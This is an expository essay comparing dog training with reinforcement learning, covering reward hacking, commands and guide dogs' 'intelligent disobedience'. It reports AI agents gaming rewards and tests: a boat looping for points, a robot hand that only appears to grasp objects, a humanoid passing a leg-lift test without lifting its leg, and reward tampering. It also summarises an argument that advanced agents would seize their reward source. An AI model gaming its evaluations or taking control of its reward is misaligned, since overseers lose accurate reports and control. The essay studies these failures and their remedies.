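Punishment can also harm a dog's relationship with its owner. In one study that Vieira de Castro and colleagues describe, dogs trained with rewards tended to show a more consistently secure attachment to their owners. A robot trained with −1s has no such attachment. The TurtleBot's inputs recorded only where the camera saw pink and orange, so its trainer could frown, shout or walk away without affecting it, as long as the trainer pressed the same buttons.

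## Rewards earned without doing the job

A trainer can only reward what someone can detect. Police want a drug dog to find drugs, for example, but at the roadside the handler sees only whether the dog sits. If the dog gets a toy every time it sits, it can earn the toy without finding anything. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and ordinary reinforcement can produce it without any cunning on the dog's part.

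### Pigeons, a dolphin and free fish

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described putting hungry pigeons in a cage where food swung into reach every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed a clear ritual. One turned anticlockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner thought that the food reinforced whatever each bird happened to be doing when it arrived, which made the bird more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery. After the food stopped coming, a bird that had learned to hop from side to side hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped.

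The rituals were real, but Skinner's explanation has not held up well. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the experiment with more systematic records. Steele (2019) reports in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* that one bird at first spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before each delivery with its head in the food opening. On Skinner's account, the food should have strengthened this behaviour more than any other. But after seven sessions, the bird abruptly switched to pecking the wall, and the other five birds made similar switches.

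*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reports that the first four pigeons tested behaved almost identically, whereas accidental reinforcement should have produced different habits in different birds. They often circled away after eating, then bobbed, stepped and bumped along the wall that held the food. When the researchers moved the food to the middle of the floor in a large chamber, pigeons circled it much as they do when foraging on the ground. The rituals therefore probably came mostly from the birds' natural feeding behaviour, like the instinctive drift that the Brelands saw in their pig. Skinner had not set his pigeons a task, so their rituals were not a way of getting food without doing one.

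Kelly, a dolphin at an oceanarium in Mississippi, did have a task, but the evidence about her is much weaker. Eveleth's *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin* relies on the memories of Tim Hoffland, the former head trainer. The dolphins got fish for bringing litter to their trainers, and a small piece earned as much as a large one. Kelly reportedly hid litter under a rock and brought it up in small pieces. In a popular version of the story, she tore off the pieces herself. When staff drained the pool, they found a pile of litter under the rocks.

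The pile is decent evidence that a dolphin was storing litter. But there seem to be no records of how often Kelly brought pieces from it, and nobody tested her, for instance by giving her more fish for larger pieces. Eveleth suggests that Kelly planned ahead and hid her strategy from the trainers. A manager at the resort where Kelly later lived attributes everything she does to her history of reinforcement. Reinforcement could easily explain the small pieces, though it is less obvious how it would explain the hiding.

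### A drug dog that nearly always alerted

The evidence about Lex, a police dog in Bloomington, Illinois, is much better because a defendant challenged his reliability in court. Lex alerted at 93% of the vehicles he sniffed, and officers found drugs after 59.5% of his alerts. His handler gave him a toy for every alert in the field. Wood (2015) called this "a terrible way to promote accurate detection" in the appeal court's opinion, *United States of America v. Larry Bentley*.

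The head of the company that trained Lex said police called the dog only when they already suspected drugs. This could explain why Lex alerted so often, but not why so many of his alerts were wrong. If both percentages describe the same searches, then out of every 100 vehicles, Lex alerted at 93, and officers found drugs in about 55 of those and nothing in the other 38. Even if the 7 vehicles he passed were all clean, he alerted at 38 of 45 clean vehicles, a specificity of at most 16%.

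The true figure may be better, because officers can miss hidden drugs and dogs can smell traces of drugs that are no longer there. But Lex also failed two simulated vehicle searches in 2012, and his department took him off duty for two weeks. The record does not prove that the toy was to blame, and his handler's suspicions may also have influenced him (see *Testing without help from the handler*).

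The court still accepted Lex's alert as evidence. It noted that other courts had accepted dogs with success rates of 57% and 43% in the field. These rates depend heavily on which vehicles the police choose, so they are a poor way to compare dogs.

### When an alert is worth the risk

Suppose a dog has sniffed a car and is unsure, and the probability that the car contains a target is p. A correct alert earns 1, a false alert costs c, and silence earns nothing. On average, an alert earns

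p − (1 − p)c

which is more than zero when

p > c/(1 + c)

A false alert may lose the dog only a little time and effort. If that loss is a tenth of the reward's value (c = 0.1), the dog does best to alert whenever the probability of a target is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Lex got the toy for false alerts too, so he did best to alert every time.

Now suppose the trainer also pays s for correct silence. Silence then earns (1 − p)s on average, and the threshold becomes

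p > (c + s)/(1 + c + s)

If s = 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. Since c and s appear only as a sum, a reward of 0.5 for correct silence raises the threshold as much as adding 0.5 to the penalty for a false alert. A trainer can therefore make a dog more cautious without punishing it.

A dog's history of rewards can push its behaviour in the same direction without the dog doing this calculation. Psychologists call the threshold a criterion. *Dog Owners’ Survey reveals Medical Alert Dogs can alert to multiple conditions* describes dogs with a high criterion as conservative and those with a low one as liberal. A conservative dog gives fewer false alerts but misses more targets. Changing the criterion doesn't improve the dog's sense of smell, so a trainer who counts only the targets found may mistake a more liberal dog for a better one.

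How sure a dog should be before it alerts depends on the job. If missing a bomb is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the dog should alert whenever the probability of a bomb is above 1%. A dog whose alert lets police search someone's car should be far surer before it alerts.

If one of five tins always holds the target, a dog that has ruled out the first four can alert at the fifth without smelling it. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020) describes dogs' tendency to give false alerts at the last position in a row. Trainers can counter this by arranging the tins in a circle, varying the number of targets, and including blank searches.

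### Paying a dog for silence

Many trainers reward only alerts, as in the Auburn schedule described earlier, but some also reward dogs for not alerting when the target is absent. In *A canine model to evaluate the effect of exercise intensity and duration* (Aviles-Rosa, Schultz and colleagues, 2024), three dogs walked or trotted on a treadmill while a machine blew odours towards them. They earned food by poking a port when they smelled the target and by leaving the port alone when they didn't. The researchers later cut the rewards for correctly leaving it alone to 40% of trials "to maintain high hit rates", but kept rewarding every correct alert.

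This is consistent with the formula. If c = 0.1 and the treats are equally good, reducing the average reward for silence from 1 to 0.4 lowers the threshold from 52% to 33%. By the end of training, the dogs gave false alerts on 5% of trials without a target and missed 2% of targets. But the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how much rewarding silence helped.

Eager working dogs may find it hard to do nothing, so some trainers teach them a second response that means "no target". In one study reviewed by Lazarowski and colleagues, dogs held their nose in a port to report the target and pushed a lever to report its absence. According to the review, rewarding such a response in searches with no target can reduce false alerts.

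In real searches, trainers rarely know when silence is correct. Police don't usually search the cars that a dog passes, so they don't find out whether it missed anything. They can check an alert, but only by searching the car, and by then the toy comes too late to mark the alert. Lex's handler avoided the delay by rewarding every alert, which meant rewarding the false ones too. (*Keeping performance up when targets and rewards are rare* covers the use of planted targets.)

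### Loopholes in games

Many well-known cases of reward hacking in AI come from games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from the researchers involved. In 2016, one team trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The boat learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire, but scored on average 20% more than human players. Much as with the circling bicycle, the agent could keep earning reward without finishing the course.

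In an early version of a StarCraft II challenge, agents earned rewards for damaging enemies' shields, which grow back. They learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of finishing the enemy off. In other runs, agents learned to leave the area where they had control of their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The designers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

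Replacing the score with a human judge doesn't always help. In a 2017 experiment, people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and chose those in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

These accounts come from people who saw the behaviour, but they are also the stories most worth retelling, so they don't show how common reward hacking is. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) offer more systematic evidence in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play the opening part of a Game Boy game and ran each experiment five times. The agents earned rewards for completing events, visiting new places, gaining levels and recovering health.

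The health reward rose with every gain in health but didn't fall with losses, so an agent could in principle keep earning it by repeatedly getting hurt and healed. Agents that started with Bulbasaur, one of the three available Pokémon, reached the first milestone 94% of the time but never reached the second, which the researchers attributed to exploiting this reward. The exploration reward was also hard to set. Without it, the agents reached no milestones. When it was ten times larger, they did little but explore, and avoided battles because battles used up time.

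### Robots that passed their tests

Robots can satisfy a reward function in equally unhelpful ways. In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025), Sripada and Warrier rewarded a simulated block-shaped robot for spinning because they wanted it to roll like a wheel. When this reward dominated, the robot rocked in place. Changing the rewards alone never produced proper rolling. The robot learned to roll only when the researchers locked two joints so that its legs formed a wheel. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes another common failure, in which a walking robot stops in front of a difficult obstacle because standing still avoids a fall. The usual remedy is an extra reward for reaching a goal, but this requires the robot to keep track of its position.

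Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, gives a detailed account of one simulated humanoid whose statistics concealed several failures. When told to stand still, it crept forward. Its reward for matching the commanded speed of zero was

exp(−v²/0.25)

where v is its actual speed in metres per second. This function is almost flat near zero. Creeping at 0.02 m/s costs only 0.0016, so even a tiny advantage from creeping, such as easier balance, can outweigh it. Bora added a penalty of 1.5 × v, which makes the same speed cost a further 0.03. The robot's drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

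At another stage, the reward function had no term for the robot's waist, which stayed twisted to its 45° limit the whole time. Bora corrected this by giving the robot a target waist angle and rewarding it for matching that angle. Yet the uncorrected policy had earned more reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fallen less often (2.8% against 5.3%).

The robot also passed a leg-lifting test without lifting its leg. The test averaged the errors of all the joints over the whole movement, so a 59° error in the lifting hip barely affected the result. Bora recommends testing the largest error and checking that the foot has left the ground. But the target movement was also physically impossible, because it would have put the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot. Seven changes to the rewards and training did not help. Once Bora corrected the movement, the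 robot could hold its foot off the ground just by playing the movement back. A trainer whose dog keeps failing might also check whether the dog is physically able to do the task.

### The wrong drawer

A policy sometimes gets better at its job while getting worse in another way. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers. The policy acted only on its observations. A separate AI model, Robometer, took the instruction and images of each attempt as input and estimated the probability of success, which served as the reward.

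Given one successful attempt and one failure, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. But most of the failures achieved very little. When the failed attempt opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each type of training:

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
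|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with repaired images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have thought that Robometer was working. The reason both outcomes increased is similar to the reason that a liberal dog finds more targets and gives more false alerts. In a simplified model of this kind of training, each outcome's share changes as follows:

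new share ∝ old share × exp(score/β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. In simulation, the starting policy opened the right drawer 17% of the time and only the wrong one 14% of the time, and did neither in the other 69% of attempts. Suppose these outcomes score 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1, and β = 0.5. After training, their shares are about 31%, 23% and 46%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores less than opening the right one, because it mostly replaces attempts that score far lower.

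This suggests that, before training, engineers can check whether any undesirable outcome scores better than the outcomes it would replace. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies where the researchers tried it. In one block-stacking task with three arrangements, they used it to identify the only one in which training would make the robot stack the wrong block more often, and the rate there rose from 20% to 69%.

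To fix this, the researchers redrew the images with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looked as if it had achieved nothing. This worked well, but it requires a simulator that can redraw the scene, and it would not detect a robot damaging the right drawer while opening it.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automated judges for robots, proposes a more general test. Engineers would score a policy with the judge used in training and with a panel of judges not used in training. If only the first score improved, the policy had probably learned to exploit that judge. The test could still fail if all the judges made the same mistake.

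Engineers can also correct a reward function after seeing how a policy behaves, but its behaviour may give them too little information. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a robot that should visit tomato plants but also gets rewards for staying at a sprinkler. One repair method learned from the robot's own attempts, in which it had gone straight to the sprinkler. The corrected rewards therefore favoured the squares nearby, so the robot never explored the tomatoes on the far side of the garden.

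### Do policies seek reward?

A dog tastes the sausage it gets and can go looking for another. Animals can also change their behaviour when a reward loses its appeal. In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets. When these rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less than the others, even though there were no pellets to remind them. In later experiments, rats with much more practice kept pressing anyway, apparently out of habit.

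The walking robot from the first section never observes its reward, which only the learning algorithm uses. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that it is therefore a mistake to assume trained policies want reward. Reward strengthens some behaviours over others, and the resulting policy may pursue something else or nothing at all. Similarly, a breeder who always chooses the calmest dogs gets calm puppies, but not puppies that want to be chosen for breeding. The comparison is imperfect because a breeder selects among random variations, whereas a learning algorithm calculates how to change each parameter.

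The drawer robot fits Turner's argument. It still opened the wrong drawers when it ran on the real arm, even though its training was over and nothing it did could earn a reward. Unlike a dog, a policy whose parameters no longer change doesn't undergo extinction.

One reply is that some policies observe their rewards, or something close to them. The Pokémon agents could see their health, levels, completed events and places visited, which were almost everything their rewards depended on. An agent that acts to raise its health reading behaves much like one that seeks reward. Some policies with a memory also receive their latest reward as an input, and can learn to repeat whatever was just rewarded.

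Other agents, such as TAMER from the previous section, choose their actions by predicting rewards. We can reasonably say that these agents aim at reward, or at least at their own predictions of it. Turner's argument applies best to policies that turn observations directly into actions, as most walking controllers do.

A third reply concerns much more capable agents. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that an agent that could form and test theories about where its rewards come from would probably try to take control of their source. Their argument depends on the agent planning to maximise its future reward, the assumption that Turner questions.

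Training can also teach a simple policy to tamper with its reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated arm that can alter its reward by staying in a certain area. Random movements rarely reveal this, but when the arm's target happened to appear in that area, a standard algorithm consistently learned to tamper. Before then, the arm showed no sign of seeking out the area, as Turner would expect. Once tampering had produced reward, the algorithm reinforced it like any other successful behaviour.

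In the paper's remedy, the agent examines a change before learning from new experience, and rejects the change if its current estimates suggest worse behaviour would follow. In the simulated control tasks, this worked without first training the agent in a separate safe environment, as long as the agent was unlikely to discover the trick by chance early on. If it did, its first estimates might already favour tampering.

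If a walking controller never observes its reward, assuming that it seeks reward doesn't help predict what it will do. Engineers could run a version of the rat experiment on a policy that receives its latest reward as an input. They would stop updating its parameters, change which action is rewarded, and see whether the policy switches to it.

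## Teaching commands and when to refuse them

Once a dog performs a behaviour reliably, the trainer uses a command to control when it happens. *Can an old rook learn new tricks* (Cornero, Lane and Clayton, 2025) defines a command as a signal that a person gives to produce a predictable response. It can be a word, a whistle, a gesture or a touch. Guide dogs must also learn when to refuse a command.

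### How a sound becomes a command

Suppose a dog sits often because sitting has earned it food. The trainer starts saying "sit" just before the dog sits, then rewards it. After a while, the trainer rewards only sits that follow the word, and the others decline through extinction. Finally, the trainer mixes "sit" with other commands, so the dog can't succeed by sitting whenever someone speaks.

Almost any sound can serve as a command. In *Factors affecting response of dogs to obedience instruction*, Braem and Mills taught dogs to jump onto a platform when they heard "uff".

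A trainer can also transfer a behaviour from one signal to another. Shepherds often start with spoken commands and move on to whistles, which carry further. In Farmers Weekly's *Sheepdog School*, a trainer describes giving the spoken command and adding the whistle as the dog responds. Some dogs learn this in a few sessions. According to learning theory, whistling first should work better, because the whistle then predicts the familiar word and the dog can start to respond before it hears the word. The article doesn't compare the two orders.

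### What the dog is responding to

A dog that sits on command may be responding to the trainer's posture instead of the word. To find out, the trainer can change one part of the signal and keep everything else the same.

*The effect of human command phonetic characteristics on auditory cognition in dogs* (2005) describes an experiment in which six dogs learned to sit and to come in response to tape recordings, which ruled out help from a person's movements. When the experimenters changed some of the speech sounds in the recordings, the dogs obeyed much less. They had evidently learned something about the sounds in each word, and were not just reacting to a voice.

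Everyday commands are much less consistent than recordings. Braem and Mills filmed 56 people telling their dogs to sit during ordinary training classes. Only 61% used the spoken command they had told the researchers they used, and only 30% used the hand signal they had described. Thirty-eight of the dogs obeyed the first command. Dogs were less likely to obey if they were not facing the handler, or if the handler said something else first. But people may also talk more to a dog that is already distracted, so the extra words did not necessarily cause the disobedience.

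A second experiment tested the extra words. Twelve dogs each had one familiar command, usually "down", and the new command "uff". The experimenter stood in the same position each time, hands behind her back, looking straight ahead. Before some commands she said "Banane", German for "banana", which meant nothing to the dogs in this setting. Hearing it first made them less likely to obey either command. Saying the dog's name immediately before the command had no significant effect, but saying the name and then pausing for two seconds weakened their response to the new command. In an unfamiliar room, the dogs also got worse at the new command but not the familiar one. Although the sample was small, the results support two easy precautions, saying the command by itself and practising it in several places before relying on it.

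A person's posture and distance also affect how well a dog obeys. The review *Canine perspective-taking* lists a study in which dogs obeyed more promptly when the person faced them. In another experiment, dogs that had learned to sit for someone standing 70 cm away made more mistakes when that person stood 140 cm away. Tone of voice may affect how long a dog keeps obeying. In *Domestic Dogs Use Contextual Information and Tone of Voice*, dogs spent longer sitting or lying down when the experimenter spoke in a commanding tone than in an informative one.

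Dogs can still learn to follow commands when they can't see a person. *Digital Technology Supporting the Remote Human-Dog Interaction* describes dogs that obeyed a recording of their owner's voice when the owner was out of sight, and others that learned to respond to vibrations. Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024), in *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses*, found that dogs responded appropriately to recorded words without any body language from their owners. People also give signals without knowing it, so a trainer who wants a dog to respond to a word alone has to test the word without other cues (see *Testing without help from the handler*).

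### Directing a dog around sheep

A shepherd can do most of the job with a few commands. The spoken versions vary, but these are common:

| Command | What the dog does |
|---|---|
| Come-bye | Circles the sheep clockwise |
| Away | Circles the sheep anticlockwise |
| Walk up | Approaches the sheep |
| Lie down | Stops |
| That'll do | Leaves the sheep and comes back |

The two circling commands, called flanks, use a collie's inherited tendency to go to the far side of the flock. If the sheep are at the centre of a clock face, the shepherd starts at six o'clock and the dog at twelve. When the shepherd walks round to nine, the dog tends to move clockwise to three to stay opposite. The command for clockwise is "come-bye", so the shepherd says it as the dog sets off. After enough repetitions, the shepherd can give the command while standing still, which is harder for the dog because it has to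 leave the position it would naturally hold.

The dog still makes many of the small adjustments itself, because no shepherd could whistle quickly enough to control every step. If the dog comes too close, the sheep may scatter, and if it stays too far back, they may stop to graze. As Karen Pryor Clicker Training explains, the shepherd whistles to tell the dog which action to perform, and only the shepherd knows whether the sheep are going to a gate or a pen. AAHA's *Shepherd/linguist sheds light on using language with border collies* (2017) includes the ability to communicate about the past and the future among the features unique to language. A shepherd has no whistle to tell the dog that the sheep will need to be in the pen later.

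Shepherds don't want complete obedience either. *A Man and His Dogs*, a Christian Science Monitor profile of a shepherd called Jock, says the dog must obey but also have "a mind of its own when necessary". For example, a dog may see a sheep break away behind a hill, out of the shepherd's sight. If the dog ignores the last whistle and heads the sheep off, it has probably done what the shepherd would have wanted.

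### Why whistles sound the way they do

The animal behaviourist Patricia McConnell, who studied shepherds' whistles with Jeffrey Baylis in the 1980s, also recorded and compared the signals of more than 110 people who worked with dogs or horses, including speakers of Basque and Quechua. The handlers used short, rapidly repeated notes to get an animal moving or speed it up, a single abrupt note to stop a fast-moving one, and long notes with little change in pitch to slow or soothe an animal. One rider made more smooching noises, closer together, as she urged her horse from a canter to a gallop.

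Handlers might agree on these sounds because people find it natural to make excited noises when they want excitement, not because the sounds work better. However, Pongracz (2009) describes a 1990 experiment in which McConnell trained young herding dogs to come, and they learned more easily from short, rising sounds than from long, falling ones. So although a command is arbitrary in that the dog has to learn it, it can be easier to learn if its sound suits the action.

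Commands also have to sound different from each other. McConnell, who admits to being a poor whistler, posted a video in which her whistles for "come-bye" and "walk up" begin too much alike, and her dog Maggie hesitates for a split second before responding. The problem would presumably be worse at 400 yards, where some of the sound may be lost. When two dogs work together, each may have its own set of whistles. According to the sheepdog association SASDA, dogs that have long worked to one type of whistle respond poorly to another. A dog sold in New Zealand may come with a recording of its whistles.

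McConnell says that her own sheep have also learned some of the whistles, especially "walk up", so she needs to practise on other people's sheep. If the sheep move off at the sound, the dog may look more obedient than it is.

Sheepdog trials display this kind of precise control, but they are a sport. The historian Theunissen reports that many British shepherds criticise the collies bred for trials and prefer a different type of dog for farm work. Success in a trial is therefore weak evidence of what a working shepherd needs.

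### Teaching a guide dog to refuse

At a road crossing, the handler and the dog each have information that the other lacks. The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* describes how they divide the work. The handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when the cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn into the handler's path or run the lights, and stays put if it isn't safe to go. One guide-dog user writes in a comment on McConnell's article that she has to rely more on the dog when wind or building work drowns out the traffic.

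The Seeing Eye called a guide dog's refusal of an unsafe command "intelligent disobedience". Pemberton (2019), in *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, traces the idea to the school's early years, using the unpublished lectures of Jack Humphrey, its head trainer in the 1930s. German shepherds at the time had a reputation as police dogs, and Konrad Most's methods demanded unconditional obedience from them. Humphrey wanted instructors to spend the first week playing with a dog, feeding it and grooming it. He also wanted them to say "forward" in a warm tone, so that the dog would take it as a request to go if it was safe. The lectures are good evidence of what Humphrey taught, but not of whether the tone of voice made dogs any better at refusing.

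Other trainers were harsher. Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*, by the trainer Pat Miller, says that 20 or 30 years earlier, trainers frightened dogs away from obstacles by striking them with a cane, and walked dogs into moving cars to teach them to stop for traffic. The article then describes a reward-based method:

1. The dog learns to move forward on command, for a click and a treat.
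2. The trainer brings it to a barrier, ditch or low branch and says "forward", but clicks and gives the treat before it can take a step.
3. The trainer touches the obstacle and encourages the dog to find a way round.
4. Once the dog reliably refuses, the trainer introduces harder cases, such as narrow gaps and eventually traffic.

The click in the second step comes before the dog has done anything, so at first the dog gets a reward for briefly standing still. The trainer repeats this at many obstacles and rewards forward movement wherever the way is clear, which teaches the dog when to stand still and when to move forward.

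To teach a dog to refuse commands in traffic, a trainer needs a vehicle whose movements someone can control. The Israel Guide Dog Center describes staging hazards such as a reversing car, a sudden drop in the pavement or a silent electric scooter. The trainer gives the command and rewards the dog for refusing, then gradually adds distractions and faster vehicles. Later, the dog's new handler has to learn not to insist when the dog refuses.

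### What the schools can and cannot show

Guide dogs clearly learn to refuse commands. International standards require it, several sources describe the training, and many handlers have experienced it. There is much less evidence about how well the training works. None of these accounts gives the proportion of unsafe commands that dogs refuse, or the proportion of safe commands they refuse needlessly.

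Some of the claims go well beyond the evidence. Miller writes that the dropout rate has "plummeted" since trainers adopted rewards, but gives no figures, and the success rates reported earlier are good reason to doubt it. The Seeing Eye says that its traffic training is the most rigorous of any guide-dog school, but doesn't compare it with the others. The Israel Guide Dog Center says that intelligent disobedience is unique to guide dogs, but a shepherd like Jock would disagree.

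The Israeli charity also tells the story of Luna, who refused twice to cross a road in Tel Aviv moments before a motorcycle ran the red light. The story may well be true, but a refusal followed by nothing doesn't make a memorable story, so we can't use a collection of such stories to judge how often the dogs are right. They also don't support the charity's claim that the dog is "thinking, analyzing, and caring".

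### Does the dog understand the danger?

A dog that refuses to cross may have judged that an approaching car could hurt someone, or it may have learned to go on "forward" if no vehicle is approaching and stay if one is. Psychologists call learning this kind of rule conditional discrimination, because the correct response to one cue depends on another. Animals can learn such rules without knowing the reason for them.

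Miller is inclined to credit the dogs with understanding. A dog can walk under a low branch that would hit its handler, so she argues that it must see the branch from the person's point of view. But a dog could also learn, through rewards and corrections, to avoid anything below a certain height. Miller is also impressed that dogs trained to refuse still go forward willingly when the way is clear. Conditional discrimination explains this just as well, since the training rewards dogs for going forward when the way is clear and refusing when it isn't.

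Experiments could help to separate the two explanations:

| Test | If the dog judges danger | If it follows a trained cue |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard unlike any in training | Refuses the first time | Often goes forward |
| A car approaching behind a solid barrier | Goes forward | Often refuses |
| A much taller handler and a branch at a new height | Allows more room at once | Needs further training |

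Experimenters would have to withhold rewards during the tests and use real hazards that they had made harmless. They would also need some unfamiliar but safe objects, because a dog that refuses to walk past anything strange may just be wary. A dog might well pass one test and fail another because, for instance, it has its own reasons to avoid being hit by a car but none to care about a branch above its head.

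Until someone runs such tests, it is safer to assume that the dog is following a trained rule, because that explains the refusals without crediting the dog with knowledge that nobody has measured. This assumption also gives trainers a reason to vary the hazards, since dogs that have practised only with noisy cars may not refuse when a quiet one approaches.

### What handlers value

*She's a dog at the end of the day* (Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues, 2017) reports telephone interviews with 63 guide-dog owners in Britain. When asked about behaviour that had pleased them, owners mentioned safety in traffic most often. One said she had twice told her dog to go forward at a main road, and it refused both times because a car was indicating.

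Owners wanted their dogs to ignore unsafe commands but leave the route to them. One complained of a dog that decided for itself where they were going: "I'd rather he didn't." Owners also found even bad behaviour easier to cope with if they could predict it, while a dog that was unreliable in traffic damaged their confidence.

For *Many Pros and a Little Cons* (2025), Glintborg, Trettvik and colleagues interviewed six Danes with their first guide dogs, and all six felt safer with them. One, who had once strayed onto railway tracks, said that the dog could be "a matter of life and death". The same person explained that the dog finds the station stairs because a treat is waiting there, so the dog may be working partly for food.

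Both studies probably give too favourable a picture. Craigon and colleagues recruited only people who currently had a dog, all from a charity's list of volunteers. Glintborg and colleagues mention a New Zealand study of 118 guide dogs in which 36% were returned before retirement age, for reasons that included health and behaviour. The people who returned those dogs might have given different accounts.

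### Missed refusals and needless ones

A dog can fail by obeying an unsafe command or by refusing a safe one. The first mistake is far worse, but training a dog to be very cautious also carries a risk. If it often refuses for no reason, its handler may stop trusting its refusals.

Suppose a handler gives 1,000 commands to cross, 10 of them unsafe. A needless refusal counts as 1 unit of harm, for the delay, and a missed refusal counts as 500, for the risk of injury.

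| | Bolder dog | More cautious dog |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commands refused | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Safe commands refused | 20 of 990 | 200 of 990 |
| Cost of missed refusals | 500 | 0 |
| Cost of needless refusals | 20 | 200 |
| Total cost | 520 | 200 |

The cautious dog is much the better choice if its handler always trusts it. But only 10 of its 210 refusals, or about 5%, are justified, compared with 9 of 29, or 31%, for the bolder dog. If the cautious dog's handler gets impatient and insists on crossing after one refusal in ten, the pair will make one dangerous crossing on average, which adds 500 and raises the total to 700. The bolder dog is then the better choice, provided that its own handler always trusts it.

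Blind handlers also find it hard to tell a justified refusal from a needless one, since a quiet car may stop or turn away without their noticing. If they praise every refusal, they may teach the dog to refuse too often, much as Lex's toy rewarded false alerts. If they praise only refusals where they heard a car, they fail to reward the ones they need most, when they can't hear the car. During training and on later visits, a sighted instructor can check whether refusals are justified.

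### Commands as numbers

A nonlinguistic policy receives a command as one or more numbers, and learns what they mean from the reward function. The reward for standing still in the previous section is a special case of a common reward for walking at any commanded speed, v*:

exp(−(v − v*)²/0.25)

where v is again the robot's actual speed. If the command is 0.5 m/s, walking at 0.5 m/s earns 1 and standing still earns only 0.37. If the command is 0, the two rewards swap. The simulator keeps changing the command, so the policy can score well only by using it. If the command were always 0.5, the policy could learn to walk at that speed and ignore the input, like a dog that has learned to sit whenever anyone speaks.

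In *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks*, Foxmere, Furman and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to follow commands made up of 14 numbers. These set its speed, turning, height, tilt, twist, gait and digging force, and whether and where it lifts a front leg. The robot always receives all 14, so to make it crawl, the operator sets forward movement and a low body height and leaves the other numbers at their defaults.

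The researchers used rewards to train eight "teacher" policies, each for a single task, such as walking, hopping or digging. They then trained one "student" policy to copy the teachers while also receiving its own rewards. It practised the eight tasks and 14 pairs of them, and got more practice at whatever it did worst.

They tested the student on seven combinations it had never practised: one pair, five sets of three and one set of four. A score of 0.5 meant it followed the commanded numbers as accurately as the teachers did. Halving a teacher's error would score about 0.73, and doubling it 0.20. The student scored between 0.55 and 0.80 on the larger combinations, and stayed upright in at least 98% of those trials. For example, it could lift a leg while tilting, crouching and twisting its body.

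This is a real success, although the student had already practised every pair of tasks within the new sets of three and four. It got its lowest score, 0.44, on the only new pair, digging while crouching. One example can't show that new pairs are generally harder, so it would be worth holding back several more to find out.

A policy could also score well while disobeying. One trained by another method walked when told to hop, yet scored 0.68 for the task, while the student, which did hop, scored 0.54. The score covered speed, tilt and height but not whether all four feet left the ground together. A third policy, trained by rewards alone, stayed upright after 99.8% of task changes. Foxmere and colleagues attribute this stability to the policy ignoring commands, though its tracking score of 0.45 suggests that it ignored them only in part. Testing whether a dog or a robot is using a signal requires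 changing the signal and checking that the behaviour changes to match.

### Making a policy refuse

A guide dog can usefully refuse a command because it sees hazards its handler can't. Foxmere and colleagues' robot senses its own body but has no camera. If an operator told it to walk off a railway platform, it couldn't detect the edge in advance, so no reward function could teach it to stop in time.

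Adding a camera would not be enough, because rewards for following commands usually penalise every refusal. Suppose the robot stands still for 100 time steps while the command is 0.5 m/s. It earns 0.37 per time step instead of 1, so it loses about 63 points by refusing, even if that prevents a fall. If the penalty for a fall is 200 points, refusing gives a higher expected reward only when the chance of a fall is above 63/200, or about 32%. Raising the penalty to 6,300 points would lower that threshold to 1%, but the robot might then stop at every harmless step.

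A designer could instead reward justified refusals, as guide-dog trainers do. The simulator stores the edge's position, so whenever the robot is about to reach it, the designer can score the robot as if the commanded speed were zero. This works only for hazards the designer has included.

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and adds a separate safety program. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described a "shield" that checks each action against a written safety rule and replaces any that would break it. An engineer can check the rule by reading it, but the shield is guaranteed to enforce it only if its model of the world is accurate.

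In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (2021), Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone proposed building a robot that could do a guide dog's job, because it would have to refuse unsafe commands and sometimes insist on another course of action. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), Mirsky argued that most AI systems designed to work with people are too obedient, and described what disobedience might look like at different levels of autonomy. Both papers set out a programme of research and leave open how often a robot guide would refuse correctly.

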